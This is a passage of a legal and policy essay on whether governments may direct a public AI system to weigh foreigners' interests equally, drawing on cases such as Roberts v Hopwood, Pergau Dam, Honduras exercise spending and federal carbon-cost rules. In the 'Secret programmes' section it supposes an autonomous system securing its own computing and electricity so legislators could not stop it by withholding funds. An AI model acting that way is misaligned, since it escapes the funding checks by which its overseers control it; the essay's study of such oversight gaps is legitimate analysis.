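Poplar was a poor borough in the East End of London with a Labour council. An Act of 1855 let the council pay its staff whatever wages it "may think fit". For 1921–22 it paid every adult employee, man or woman, at least £4 a week, and it kept to that figure as the cost of living fell over the year from 176% to 82% above its prewar level. The district auditor, who checked the council's accounts, decided the wages were excessive and ordered the councillors to repay £5,000 personally.

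The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld him in *Roberts v Hopwood* (1925). The judges read "think fit" as "reasonably think fit". The council had picked a round figure without considering what other employers paid or how prices had changed, so they considered the excess a gift rather than a wage. Lord Atkinson compared councillors who spend other people's contributions to "trustees or managers of the property of others". He accused them of following "eccentric principles of socialistic philanthropy" and a feminist ambition for equal pay. Few people today would defend his view of equal pay, and critics have long read the case as judges enforcing their own politics. Still, a borough that built an AI with w = 1 would have been engaged in philanthropy on a much larger scale than Poplar was.

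The second famous case was about bus and Underground fares. Labour won control of the Greater London Council (GLC) in May 1981 after promising to cut fares by a quarter. To pay for the cut, the GLC ordered the London boroughs to collect an extra rate of 6.1 pence in the pound. The lower fares would cost about £69 million. The GLC also lost about £50 million in central government grants as a penalty for the extra spending, so ratepayers faced a bill of roughly £119 million. Bromley, a Conservative borough on the edge of London with no Underground station, went to court.

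The Law Lords decided unanimously for Bromley in December 1981 (*Bromley v Greater London Council*, reported 1983). Much of their reasoning concerned the Transport (London) Act 1969, which required the GLC to promote "integrated, efficient and economic" transport. They thought "economic" ruled out running the network at a heavy loss as a matter of social policy. Lord Diplock relied more directly on fiduciary duty. He said the GLC owed duties to both passengers and ratepayers and had to strike a fair balance between them, which it failed to do when it took on a further £50 million of cost that bought no extra transport. Some of the judges also criticized the councillors for treating their election promise as binding instead of reconsidering it once they knew about the grant penalty.

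The duty still allows councils to be generous. In 1983 the High Court approved a second GLC plan for cheaper fares, after the council had properly considered the cost to ratepayers. Councils owed the duty to the people and firms that paid rates in their area, whatever their nationality, and this included companies, which had no vote. Poplar owed no such duty to a British citizen in Leeds. An opponent of equal weighting who relied on these cases would therefore have to argue on behalf of taxpayers, many of whom aren't citizens.

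### Ministers and Parliament

It is doubtful that the doctrine applies to central government. A council has only the powers statutes give it, and the judges in both cases were largely interpreting those statutes. Courts can also stop ministers who exceed their powers, but no English court seems to have struck down a minister's spending for breach of a fiduciary duty to taxpayers.

The older cases support the opposite view. In *Kinloch v Secretary of State for India* (1882), soldiers sued for their share of captured property that Queen Victoria had granted to the Secretary of State "in trust" for those who took it. Lord Selborne distinguished ordinary trusts, which courts enforce, from trusts "in the higher sense", which are governmental duties that courts don't enforce. Bray and Miller cite the case as the start of a long line of Commonwealth decisions, including *Tito v Waddell (No 2)* (1977),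 in which the inhabitants of a Pacific island stripped by phosphate mining failed to hold the Crown to a trustee's duties.

No court can set aside an Act of Parliament for being disloyal to taxpayers, because Acts are the highest form of law in the United Kingdom. In *Prescott v Birmingham Corporation* (1955), the Court of Appeal stopped a city from giving older residents free bus travel, ruling that this was a gift from the ratepayers to one group. Parliament passed an Act that same year allowing existing schemes of that kind to continue. If a fiduciary duty did prevent British officials from directing an AI to serve all of humanity equally, Parliament could remove that obstacle with an ordinary statute.

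### A company that chose humanity

In April 2018, the AI developer OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles that declared, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI was then a nonprofit corporation in Delaware. Its founders could choose its purpose because they were setting up a new organization with donors' money, and anyone who disliked the purpose could decline to give.

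Miller and Gold's *Fiduciary Governance* (2015) distinguishes two kinds of mandate in private law. Usually a fiduciary looks after particular people's affairs, but under a "governance mandate" the fiduciary pursues a purpose, as charities do. A ministry could in principle have a purpose like OpenAI's, but only the legislature can give it one. Taxpayers also have no right to withhold the money that funds the ministry. A minister who announced that her department's primary fiduciary duty was now to humanity would be changing its purpose without authority, like a trustee who rewrites the deed of a trust set up for orphans.

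The sentence in OpenAI's Charter was never quite as strong as it sounded. Despite its name, the Charter is not the company's founding legal document, and a villager in Azerbaijan could not have sued OpenAI under it. OpenAI's legally enforceable duties came from the nonprofit's charitable purpose, and state attorneys general were mainly responsible for enforcing them. From 2019 OpenAI also had a for-profit arm, whose investors accepted that the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

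That precedence narrowed when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its purpose is still to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, but Delaware law requires the directors to balance that purpose against the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of others whom the company materially affects. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. Humanity's interest therefore still comes first on those questions, but is one of several interests to balance in most other business, including prices and products.

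Under Delaware law, directors also owe no duty to a person merely because she has an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing rule, and those who sue must generally hold at least 2% of the shares between them. Apart from those shareholders and the Foundation, the two attorneys general are the main outside check on OpenAI's promise to humanity, and each is elected by the voters of a single American state.

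## May tax money be spent for the benefit of foreigners, and who can object?

Unlike OpenAI's donors, taxpayers have to pay, so legislatures decide what the money is for. That purpose can include helping foreigners. The United States has bought food for Venezuelans, and Britain has helped pay for a dam in Malaysia. An official who wants a state's AI to serve everyone needs money that can legally be spent on foreigners. If she uses other money, her order is unlawful, but it may stand unless someone is able to object.

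### Purpose, time and amount

Under Article I of the US Constitution, nobody may draw money from the Treasury without an appropriation. In *CFPB v. CFSA* (2024), the Supreme Court held that, to count as an appropriation, a law need only identify a source of public money and the purposes for which officials may spend it. An agency must spend the money for an authorized purpose, within the period Congress allowed and without exceeding the amount Congress provided. The standard guide to these rules is *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2017), written by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

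Under 31 U.S.C. § 1301(a), which Congress first enacted in 1809, agencies may apply appropriations "only to the objects for which the appropriations were made" unless another law provides otherwise. Officials have long read this literally, even when a looser reading would save money. Under an 1899 decision, money for surveys in the United States could not be used to map Puerto Rico. Under a 1905 decision, a generating plant meant for Baltimore's customs house could not be installed in a nearby post office, although it would have served both buildings and cut costs.

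Congress can't list every purchase in advance, so an appropriation also covers the necessary expenses of its object. Under GAO's three-step test, the expense must contribute directly to the object, no law may prohibit it, and it must not fall within another appropriation. The agency needn't show that it would fail without the expense. But an official may not spend money merely because she thinks the expense is a good idea, or because it would serve "some social purpose in the abstract sense". The good of humanity, taken by itself, is a fair example of such a purpose.

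An agency that carries money into another year must still spend it for its original purpose. The US government went 42 days without new appropriations in October and November 2025, and the Defense Department relied partly on money appropriated earlier. It had started the fiscal year with $382.4 billion that it had not yet committed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. It could use that money only for the purposes in the earlier acts.

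The Antideficiency Act bars federal employees from committing more money than they have or committing it before Congress appropriates it, as GAO's *Antideficiency Act* explains. It also bars them from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies, so an AI company generally couldn't donate its engineers' labour if Congress refused to fund the work. Violators can be suspended without pay or removed from their jobs. *Antideficiency Act Background* gives the maximum penalty for a knowing and wilful violation as a $5,000 fine and two years in prison, though it appears that nobody has ever been convicted.

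### A defense agency sets w = 1

Congress provided about $35.0 billion for defense-wide research and testing in fiscal 2026, according to OpenOMB's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-wide*. Suppose an agency spends $1 billion of that money on computing for a new AI system, and the agency's director orders the engineers to set w = 1.

Buying the computers is probably lawful, because military AI is an ordinary subject of defense research. The order to change w from 0.3 to 1 costs almost nothing, because an engineer can make the change in an afternoon and the chips and electricity cost the same either way. The purpose statute limits what an agency buys, so it is hard to use the statute to challenge the value of w alone.

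The difficulty arises when the system recommends how to use its own computing time. At w = 1, it might propose using 70% of that time for a tuberculosis vaccine, because the disease kills more than a million people a year, very few of them American. The director could argue that troops serve abroad and that epidemics destabilize countries, which might satisfy the first step. Perhaps no law prohibits the work. But Congress funds global health through other appropriations, so spending the $700 million this way would probably fail the third step.

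The director can still apply equal weighting (w = 1) when choosing among defense projects, but she can't use it to justify spending defense money on something else. If two missile-defense designs protect American forces about equally well and one also protects several foreign cities, the agency may choose that one even if it costs somewhat more, because both designs are defense research and the purpose statute doesn't require the agency to choose the option that is best for Americans. The agency's other statutes might restrict her further.

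She could not get around this by hiring a contractor, even one with a mission to benefit humanity, because an agency may not use a contract or grant to achieve a purpose that it couldn't fund directly. She could still argue that equal weighting keeps Americans safer, but in 1984 GAO accepted a similar claim about the benefits of aid and found the spending unlawful anyway.

### The clinics in Honduras

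Between August 1983 and February 1984, about 12,000 American troops took part in Ahuas Tara II, a military exercise in Honduras. Their medical teams treated more than 46,000 civilian patients and 37,000 animals and gave 100,000 immunizations, and Navy engineers built a school. The armed forces mostly paid for this from their operation and maintenance funds, which cover day-to-day running costs. A congressman asked whether it was legal to use the funds this way, and GAO (1984) concluded that it was not.

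The Pentagon argued that the work trained its medics and that goodwill in the region improved military readiness. GAO did not dispute either benefit. But Congress had separately appropriated money for health, education and development abroad, which the aid agencies administered, so the Pentagon could not use its own funds for the work. Its general counsel had already conceded that the Pentagon had no separate authority for humanitarian work and could do it only on behalf of other agencies that paid for it, or under some similar law.

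An agency can often repair this kind of violation by moving the charge to the right account, if that account still has money. If no account had money for the purpose, the agency has also broken the Antideficiency Act. The director could perhaps persuade another department to pay for the tuberculosis work from a global health account, but it is hard to think of an account that would cover an open-ended order to serve humanity.

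Congress responded two years later by authorizing some of what the troops had done. The 1986 provision, 10 U.S.C. § 401, appears with its later amendments in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. It lets the armed forces provide medical care, dig wells and build simple roads during authorized operations abroad. The Secretary of State must approve, and the money, apart from minor costs, must come from funds Congress appropriated for such work. The activity must also promote the security interests of both the United States and the host country. A project that left Americans worse off, like option D, could hardly meet that condition.

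### What "the general Welfare of the United States" covers

If an agency lacks money it may use for this purpose, Congress could try to provide it. Article I lets Congress tax to "provide for the common Defence and general Welfare of the United States", and opponents of foreign aid have long stressed the words "of the United States".

In January 1794, Congress debated whether to spend public money on refugees who had fled to Baltimore from the revolution in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti. James Madison, then a congressman, objected that "Charity is no part of the legislative duty of the government", according to the record in *On the Memorial of the Relief Committee of Baltimore*. He doubted that anyone could find a clause in the Constitution authorizing the relief. Samuel Dexter thought the relief was private charity, not general welfare. Elias Boudinot replied that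 Congress already paid for pensions, relief to Indians and the support of prisoners. Madison answered that those cases fell under the law of nations, over which the federal government had express power.

His objection was narrower than the famous sentence suggests, because he also thought Congress could find some other way to help. Congress did so within five weeks. The act, printed in *Private Acts of the Third Congress of the United States*, provided up to $15,000 for needy refugees living in the United States. On paper, this was closer to an advance to France than a gift, because Congress provisionally charged the money to the French Republic, to which the United States still owed debts from the Revolutionary War, and ordered the payments to stop after six months unless France accepted the charge.

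Congress used no such device in 1812, when an earthquake killed thousands of people in and around Caracas. It authorized the President to spend $50,000 on food for Venezuela, an amount the House had approved by 45 votes to 29. Madison, who was then President, signed the act. One can reconcile his two positions, since a gift to a new republic that might become a friend and customer is partly diplomacy, but he may also have become less strict.

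The Irish famine revived the argument in 1847. The Senate passed a bill to spend $500,000 on food for Ireland and Scotland, but the House did not pass it. President Polk wrote in his diary that he would have vetoed it because he thought Congress had no power to spend public money this way. Congress instead lent two warships to private citizens to carry donated food across the Atlantic.

No court ruled on any of these episodes, and when the Supreme Court interpreted the clause, it left Congress almost free to decide what to spend money on. In *United States v. Butler* (1936), it rejected Madison's view that Congress may spend only on subjects listed elsewhere in the Constitution. A year later, in *Helvering v. Davis*, it upheld federal old-age pensions. Justice Cardozo wrote that Congress decides what serves the general welfare unless its choice is "clearly wrong, a display of arbitrary power".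 In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court again deferred to Congress, which had reduced highway grants to states with a drinking age below 21. In a footnote, it questioned whether judges can enforce the general welfare requirement at all.

A court would therefore very probably accept a statute that funded an AI for all of humanity, especially if Congress found that equal weighting made war less likely. Option D is also more familiar here, because any gift abroad that brings nothing back leaves citizens slightly poorer so that foreigners can gain more. Congress has made such gifts for two centuries, and no court has struck one down on that ground. But Congress fixed the amount of each gift, and Americans kept nearly everything else. An instruction that gave Americans 4% of the weight in every decision would give away much more. A lawyer could reasonably argue that it no longer aimed at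 the welfare of the United States, but would probably lose, because under *Helvering* Congress makes that judgment.

### Purposes in aid law

Modern aid statutes usually give both foreign and domestic reasons for aid. The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 commits the United States to helping people in developing countries escape hunger, poverty and disease, and links this to the security and prosperity of Americans. Its disaster relief section relies more simply on Americans' humanitarian concern. The act also lets foreign armies use American equipment for public works, but military needs come first. In 1965 a congressional committee insisted that such programmes be "neither extensive nor expensive", a phrase GAO quoted in the Honduras decision.

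Britain's International Development Act 2002 lets a minister give development aid to improve the welfare of people abroad if she is satisfied that it is likely to reduce poverty. She needn't show any benefit to Britain. Even this act would not authorize equal weighting, because it is about poverty, and a humanity-wide mandate would count Swiss bankers as fully as subsistence farmers.

### The Pergau Dam

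The leading British case on aid spending began with an arms deal. Statewatch's *UK* recounts that in 1988 the British government agreed to link aid for Malaysia to Malaysian purchases of British weapons, and that it later claimed to have cut the link. Meanwhile, a British consortium wanted public support for a hydroelectric dam on the Pergau river, and in 1989 Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher offered Malaysia aid to build it.

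The estimated cost then rose. Economists at the Overseas Development Administration, the government's aid department, found that Malaysia could produce electricity more cheaply by burning gas. The department advised that the project was uneconomic and an abuse of the aid programme, according to *Regina v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs*, a case summary. Its senior official, Sir Tim Lankester, would not authorize the aid, worth £234 million, without a written order from a minister. Douglas Hurd, the Foreign Secretary, gave the order in 1991 because he thought that breaking Thatcher's promise would damage Britain's credibility and its relations with Malaysia.

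The World Development Movement, a campaign group on aid and poverty, asked the British government to promise that it would pay no more towards the Pergau dam in Malaysia. Douglas Hurd, the Foreign Secretary, refused. The group then challenged two of his decisions in the High Court in *R v Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (decided in 1994 but usually cited as 1995). Under the Overseas Development and Co-operation Act 1980, a minister could give aid for the purpose of promoting another country's development, maintaining its economy or improving its people's welfare. Hurd's lawyers argued that it was for him to judge whether the dam did any of these things.

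Lord Justice Rose and Mr Justice Scott Baker disagreed. They accepted that a minister with a genuine development purpose could also consider British political and commercial interests. But they read the act as covering only *sound* development, and they found this project, in words quoted in *Regina v Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs*, "so economically unsound that there is no economic argument in favour of the case". Because the spending had no purpose that the act allowed, they declared it unlawful despite Hurd's diplomatic reasons.

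Hurd had also argued that the group had no right to sue because neither it nor its members had lost anything that other taxpayers hadn't. The court considered standing together with the strength of the case. It took into account the importance of upholding the law, the seriousness of the breach and the likelihood that nobody else would bring a responsible challenge. It also gave weight to the group's prominent role in aid policy, one of the factors in *Standing*, a textbook note from Oxford University Press. *Standing* compares the case with an earlier one in which small businesses objected to other people's tax treatment. The House of Lords denied them standing but said that it would have heard a complaint about exceptionally grave or widespread illegality.

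Hurd did not appeal. The government kept its promise to Malaysia by using money from outside the aid budget, so the lawsuit protected the aid programme but did not stop the dam.

The Pentagon had used national money to help foreigners, while Hurd had used money meant for foreigners to protect British diplomacy. Both broke the same rule, which could eventually protect a mandate to serve all of humanity. If Parliament funded an AI to weigh everyone equally, a minister who quietly lowered w to 0.3 to please British voters could face the same kind of lawsuit if the change were discovered.

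### Aid that governments do not pay

A government can also keep money from benefiting foreigners by not spending it. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump paused American foreign development aid and described the system that delivered it as "not aligned with American interests". Aid groups sued, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave in place an order requiring the government to pay nearly $2 billion for work already done. A federal judge then ruled that the President had probably usurped Congress's power by refusing to spend what Congress had appropriated.

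On appeal in August 2025, two of three judges decided that the groups had no right to bring their constitutional claim. Trump then proposed to cancel about $4 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before Congress had to respond. In September the Supreme Court let him withhold it while the litigation continued. The majority thought that the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which regulates a President's refusal to spend, probably prevented private groups from suing to enforce these appropriations. It also gave weight to the harm that an order to spend might do to the President's conduct of foreign affairs. Three justices dissented. The Court's order was provisional, but the money expired a few days later.

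According to GAO, the 1974 act requires the Comptroller General, who heads the agency, to tell Congress when a President withholds money without properly reporting it. He can also sue to release the money. Before 2025 a Comptroller General had sued only once, in 1975, and that case ended when the administration released the funds. Congress has continued to fund aid, and the act Trump signed in February 2026 provides roughly $50 billion for diplomacy and foreign assistance. A President who opposed giving foreigners equal weight could withhold funds for a humanity-wide AI system until they expired, and the foreigners the system was meant to benefit would probably have no remedy.

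Britain's statutory target for foreign aid can't be enforced in court. The International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015 requires the minister to ensure that Britain spends 0.7% of national income on aid every year. If she misses the target, she must explain why to Parliament. Section 3 makes that explanation the only form of accountability and provides that missing the target doesn't affect the lawfulness of anything the government does. Ministers cut aid to 0.5% from 2021, and in February 2025 Keir Starmer, the Prime Minister, announced a further cut to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence. Neither government repealed the act first. A similarly worded statute requiring a public AI to serve all of humanity equally would oblige ministers to explain any failure to Parliament, but would give no one grounds to sue them.

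### Who can sue in the United States

American courts are much stricter about standing than the judges in the Pergau case. A plaintiff must show a concrete personal injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Paying federal taxes almost never qualifies. In *Frothingham v. Mellon* (1923), the Supreme Court dismissed a taxpayer's challenge to federal grants for reducing maternal and infant deaths because her interest in the Treasury's money was tiny and shared with millions of others. A $1 billion AI programme would cost the average filer about $6, based on roughly 160 million individual tax returns a year.

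*Flast v. Cohen* (1968) created one exception, for taxpayers who objected to federal money for teaching in religious schools. They had standing because they challenged a spending programme of Congress itself and relied on the ban on establishing a religion, which specifically limits congressional spending. *Hein v. Freedom From Religion Foundation* (2007) kept the exception narrow. Taxpayers there objected to conferences that promoted religious charities, but their case failed because the executive had paid for the conferences from its general budget, without specific instruction from Congress.

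An official who set w = 1 on her own authority would fall outside the exception, both because her order wouldn't establish a religion and because Congress wouldn't have made it. A complaint that the spending didn't serve the general welfare would presumably fall outside it too.

In *Dickson v. Ford* (1975), a taxpayer tried to use the exception for spending that supports religion to challenge $2.2 billion in military assistance to Israel. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case because whether to help Israel was a political question for Congress and the President. In *Lamont v. Woods* (1991), however, another appeals court let taxpayers challenge American grants to religious schools abroad. It could decide that case without ruling on whether the United States should support a particular ally. A suit over how much an AI should value foreigners would be more like *Dickson*.

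Someone the system directly harmed would have a much better claim to standing. If officials followed its advice to move medicine from a Texas hospital to a foreign one, the hospital would have a concrete loss. Even such a loss may not be enough. In 2019 the Trump administration moved $2.5 billion of military money to a border wall, and environmental groups whose members used the land where it would go sued. The Supreme Court let construction continue because the groups probably had no right to sue under the spending law they said the administration had broken.

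Members of Congress can't easily challenge such spending in court. *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) prevents individual members from suing merely because a law reduces their power. A federal appeals court allowed the House to sue over the border wall in 2020, but the Supreme Court vacated the ruling after the dispute had ended. In Germany, by contrast, a quarter of the Bundestag's members can ask the Federal Constitutional Court to review a budget law without showing that it harmed them. In 2023 an opposition group used this procedure to overturn the transfer of €60 billion in unused pandemic borrowing to a climate fund. Members could use it to challenge a budget law that funded the mandate, but not a minister's instruction that had no basis in legislation.

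### Auditors, budgets and impeachment

Where nobody can sue, the remaining checks are mostly Congress and its auditor, GAO. According to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026), an agency that breaks the Antideficiency Act must report all the relevant facts to the President and Congress and send GAO a copy. If an agency does not report a violation that GAO has found, GAO tells Congress itself. GAO doesn't need an injured plaintiff to act, but it does need to see the spending, and it can't force the executive to accept its reading of the law.

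In 2011 Congress barred the White House science office from using its money for joint activities with China. The office still spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials, and GAO found that it had broken both the ban and the Antideficiency Act. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not restrict the President's diplomacy in this way. Congress could similarly ban spending money to set an AI's foreign weight above some figure, and an official who defied the ban would fail the second of GAO's three steps. But a President who considered the weight part of his foreign policy might make the same constitutional argument.

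A committee can also question the secretary in public, demand documents and cut her budget. In Britain, the senior civil servant responsible for a department's money can also refuse to proceed with spending that seems improper or poor value until a minister orders it in writing. The government normally publishes these orders. Lankester's objection gave auditors, Parliament and eventually the World Development Movement much of their evidence about Pergau.

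Impeachment is slower, and conviction needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In 2019 President Trump held back military aid that Congress had approved for Ukraine, and the House impeached him over it. GAO decided in January 2020 that his budget office had broken the Impoundment Control Act by delaying the Pentagon's share. The Senate acquitted him three weeks later. Senators who wanted an AI to favour Americans might convict a President who secretly set w = 1, but they would be judging his policy as much as whether he had complied with an appropriation.

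### Secret programmes

A classified programme weakens nearly all of these checks. The hospital in Texas might learn that it had lost its medicine but not that an AI had recommended the transfer, let alone what value of w led to the recommendation. If it guessed correctly and sued, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to keep the evidence out of court.

In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), a taxpayer argued that the Constitution required the government to publish the CIA's spending. The Supreme Court denied him standing. It acknowledged that perhaps nobody could bring the claim and took this as a sign that the Constitution leaves the matter to Congress and the voters. But voters can hardly hold officials accountable for a secret instruction to an AI.

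The rules on purpose are also looser for the CIA. A 1949 act lets it spend money without regard to the ordinary laws on government spending, and the director's certificate alone is sufficient proof of confidential expenses. The agency has also long resisted GAO audits. The main outside check is therefore the few legislators on the intelligence and appropriations committees, who see secret budgets and can refuse to approve them. A budget line for a large AI model would not necessarily show how the model weighs foreigners' interests, so the legislators would have to ask.

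Congressional committees could repeatedly question officials about an instructed system, because officials would keep approving its recommendations and would need new money every year. An autonomous sovereign system might need much less from Congress after the first appropriation. By law, money that an agency earns normally goes to the Treasury, and the agency can't spend it without permission. But if the system could obtain its own computing power and electricity, a committee that later discovered the instruction to serve all of humanity equally couldn't stop the system by refusing to fund it.

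## How do officials count foreigners when they weigh costs and benefits?

Federal economists have been answering the question of how much to value foreigners since at least 1992, and a legislator could ask the same question about an AI. Before an agency issues a major regulation, it usually has to estimate the benefits and costs. If some of the benefits go to people in Bangladesh, someone must decide whether to add them to the total. That decision amounts to choosing a foreign weight w, although officials don't call it that.

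### Two versions of Circular A-4

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews major regulations, tells agencies how to weigh costs and benefits in Circular A-4. The 2003 version told analysts to focus on benefits and costs to citizens and residents of the United States, and to report any effects beyond the borders separately. The main total therefore gave effects on foreigners abroad no weight (w = 0).

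In OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), the Biden administration loosened this. Section 3a still put citizens and residents first "in many circumstances", but it allowed analysts to include noncitizens living abroad in the primary analysis where that was particularly appropriate. It gave four examples:

- Effects on foreigners are a useful proxy for effects on Americans that are hard to estimate.
- They are a useful proxy for national interests, such as security or diplomacy, that the figures for individual Americans miss.
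- Regulating on the basis of global effects might induce other countries to do the same.
- Domestic or international law requires or supports a global calculation.

None of these reasons is that a foreigner's life matters as much as an American's. The first two use effects on foreigners to measure effects on American interests, and the third is mostly a bargaining strategy. Only the fourth could require officials to weigh foreigners equally for its own sake, and only if another law already required it.

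Both versions fully counted U.S. residents as well as citizens, so they included a Mexican living in Ohio and an American living in Mexico City. Under the 2023 text, an analyst who counted benefits to people abroad generally had to count costs to them too. If she left foreigners out, she still had to include effects that reached Americans through other countries, such as higher prices in American shops caused by a foreign manufacturer's costs. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* notes that OMB kept the global point of view in some cases after public comment.

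### What one ton of carbon dioxide costs

Counting foreigners greatly changes the social cost of carbon, which is the estimated damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Federal agencies have used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it is emitted, so most of the damage falls on people outside the United States.

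The figures below are for a ton emitted in 2020, in the dollars of slightly different years.

| Administration | Whose damage | Discount rate | Cost per metric ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Trump | US only | 7% | about $1 |
| First Trump | US only | 3% | about $7 |
| Biden, interim figure of 2021 | Worldwide | 3% | $51 |
| Biden, EPA figure of 2023 | Worldwide | 2% | $190 |

The discount rate sets how fast future damage loses value. At 3%, $100 of damage 80 years from now counts as about $9 today, while at 7% it counts as 45 cents. Much of the spread in the table comes from differences in this rate rather than from how officials count foreigners. The rise from $51 to $190, both global figures, came from a lower discount rate and newer research on damages.

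The two estimates at 3% isolate the foreign weight fairly well, because they come from the same family of models. If Americans bear $7 of the damage and everyone else bears $44, the cost of a ton is

7 + 44w

which gives $7 at w = 0 and $51 at w = 1. Suppose a regulation would cost Americans $30 for each ton it prevents, and has no other benefits. It passes only if w is above 23/44, or about 0.52. At w = 1 the agency should adopt the rule even though Americans lose $23 on every ton, so this is option D in a realistic setting.

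Officials have switched between these weights several times without an act of Congress. The Obama administration adopted a global estimate of damage in 2010, while the 2003 circular was still in force. Trump's officials switched to domestic damage in 2017, Biden's switched back in 2021, and Trump's abandoned the global estimate again in 2025.

### Should Americans pay for damage in other countries?

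Many economists who favour counting only domestic costs and benefits still care about foreigners. They argue that benefit-cost analysis, which compares what people would pay for a policy with what it costs them, is meant to tell a government whether its own public gains. If Americans care about flood victims in Bangladesh, analysts can count what Americans would pay to prevent the floods as an American benefit. This gives foreigners some weight, but the weight depends on how much citizens care about them, and most people's charitable giving suggests it is much less than a citizen's.

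In a 2016 article, Ted Gayer and Kip Viscusi pointed out that applying a global perspective to every policy would change far more than climate rules. A dollar of poverty relief does more good in Malawi than in Ohio, and new immigrants' gains would dominate most analyses of immigration policy. No administration has proposed counting foreigners that way in every policy, so choosing the global view for carbon alone needs a special reason.

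The experts OMB asked to review the 2023 draft made similar points. Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt, recommended that agencies report domestic benefits whenever they report global ones. *Advice on guidance peer review of draft Circular A-4 regulatory analysis* argues that the primary analysis should cover citizens and residents within the country's borders. It accepts that using a global value might make international agreements more likely, but argues that the gain would depend on uncertain negotiation and compliance.

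The reason usually given for counting global damage from carbon in particular is reciprocity. Other countries' emissions harm Americans too. If every government counts only the damage at home, each will cut too little and all will be worse off. By using the global figure, the United States pays for some cuts that mostly help others, in the hope that others will do the same for it.

If Americans pay $51 to prevent a ton of emissions, they get $7 of benefit directly and need another $44 to break even. Each ton that another country cuts in response is worth another $7 to them, so a ton cut at home must lead to about 6.3 tons of cuts abroad. If preventing a ton costs $30, it must lead to about 3.3 tons of cuts abroad.

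In 2021 the Rhodium Group, a research firm, found that other countries had pledged to cut 6.1 to 6.8 tons of emissions for each ton the United States pledged to cut. That is close to the break-even figure, but it probably overstates how much other countries cut in response to American cuts. Countries don't always keep their pledges, and many would have pledged something regardless of what the United States did. To justify the full $51 on national grounds, nearly all of those foreign cuts would have to be a response to American ones. I suspect the true ratio is well below that, though it could easily be large enough to justify more than $7.

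Reciprocity also can't justify an unconditional w = 1. If a better estimate showed that each ton cut in America led to only two tons of cuts abroad, the same argument would justify paying up to $21 a ton. Under this argument the foreign weight is an investment, as it was for the secretary when she defended equal weighting as a way to keep Americans safe.

### Zero Zone and the refrigerators

Courts have ruled on both kinds of estimate. In 2014 the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators. Zero Zone, a small manufacturer, challenged them along with two trade associations. Among other things, they objected that the department had counted the benefits of lower carbon emissions to the whole world but only the costs inside the United States, even though the statute required it to consider the need for *national* energy and water conservation.

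The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the standards in *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016). It had no doubt that Congress meant to let the department consider the social cost of carbon. It also accepted the department's explanation for using the global figure, which was that climate change is a global externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Saving energy nationally has effects worldwide, so the department could reasonably consider those effects when setting national policy. The manufacturers had not identified any global costs that the department should have set against the global benefits.

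This case is the best American precedent for an official who wants to count foreigners under a statute that doesn't mention them. The agency won even though the statute's text included the word "national." But the department estimated that the standards would save buyers more on electricity than the better equipment cost them, even without counting the benefits of lower carbon emissions. The judges therefore never had to decide whether gains abroad could justify a net loss at home.

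### Two courts and one methane rule

A methane regulation came closer to testing that. In 2016 the Bureau of Land Management, which manages oil and gas leases on federal land, told companies to vent and burn off less gas. The bureau estimated that the rule's benefits exceeded its costs, but only because it included the worldwide climate benefit of less methane. In 2018, under Trump, the bureau repealed most of the rule. This time it counted only domestic climate damage, so the benefits lost through repeal seemed very small.

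California and other challengers sued, and in July 2020 a federal district court threw out the repeal in *California v. Bernhardt*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers thought the bureau had discarded the best available estimates, and that a presidential order withdrawing them could not change what the best science was. She also found that the domestic figure didn't properly measure harm to Americans, because it left out Americans living abroad (including troops), American companies' foreign property and suppliers, and the migration and instability that climate change might cause.

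Three months later a federal judge in Wyoming struck down most of the original 2016 rule. He held that the bureau had overstepped by using a law about preventing waste to regulate air quality. He also faulted it for failing to consider the domestic costs and benefits separately. The California judge had faulted the repeal for roughly the opposite reason.

The Wyoming decision is a reason to be careful about reading *Zero Zone* broadly, since the foreign benefits in the Wyoming case made the difference between a gain and a loss. *Bernhardt* also helps foreigners less than it first appears to, because the judge's most specific complaint was that the bureau had missed harm that reaches *Americans* through other countries. An agency could meet that complaint with a better domestic estimate and still leave w at zero.

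Several states sued over the Biden administration's $51 figure before any agency had applied it to them. A district judge in Louisiana blocked its use in February 2022, but an appeals court suspended his order within weeks and ended the case that October because the states lacked standing. Another appeals court rejected a similar suit the same month. A challenger generally has to wait for a particular regulation that uses the figure and harms her.

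### When the statute is silent

Together, these decisions allow officials to count effects on foreigners when a statute is silent, provided that they explain their reasoning and the effects relate to the statute's subject. They don't require officials to give those effects any particular weight. An official who chose w = 0 and gave a good account of the effects on Americans would probably win in court too, at least where no other law requires more.

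Agencies may have less room to count foreigners now than when *Zero Zone* was decided. Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to find the best reading themselves. The Court still recognized that Congress sometimes gives agencies discretion, for example by telling them to do what is "appropriate". A statute with such a word would give an agency more room to count foreigners than one that lists the permitted factors.

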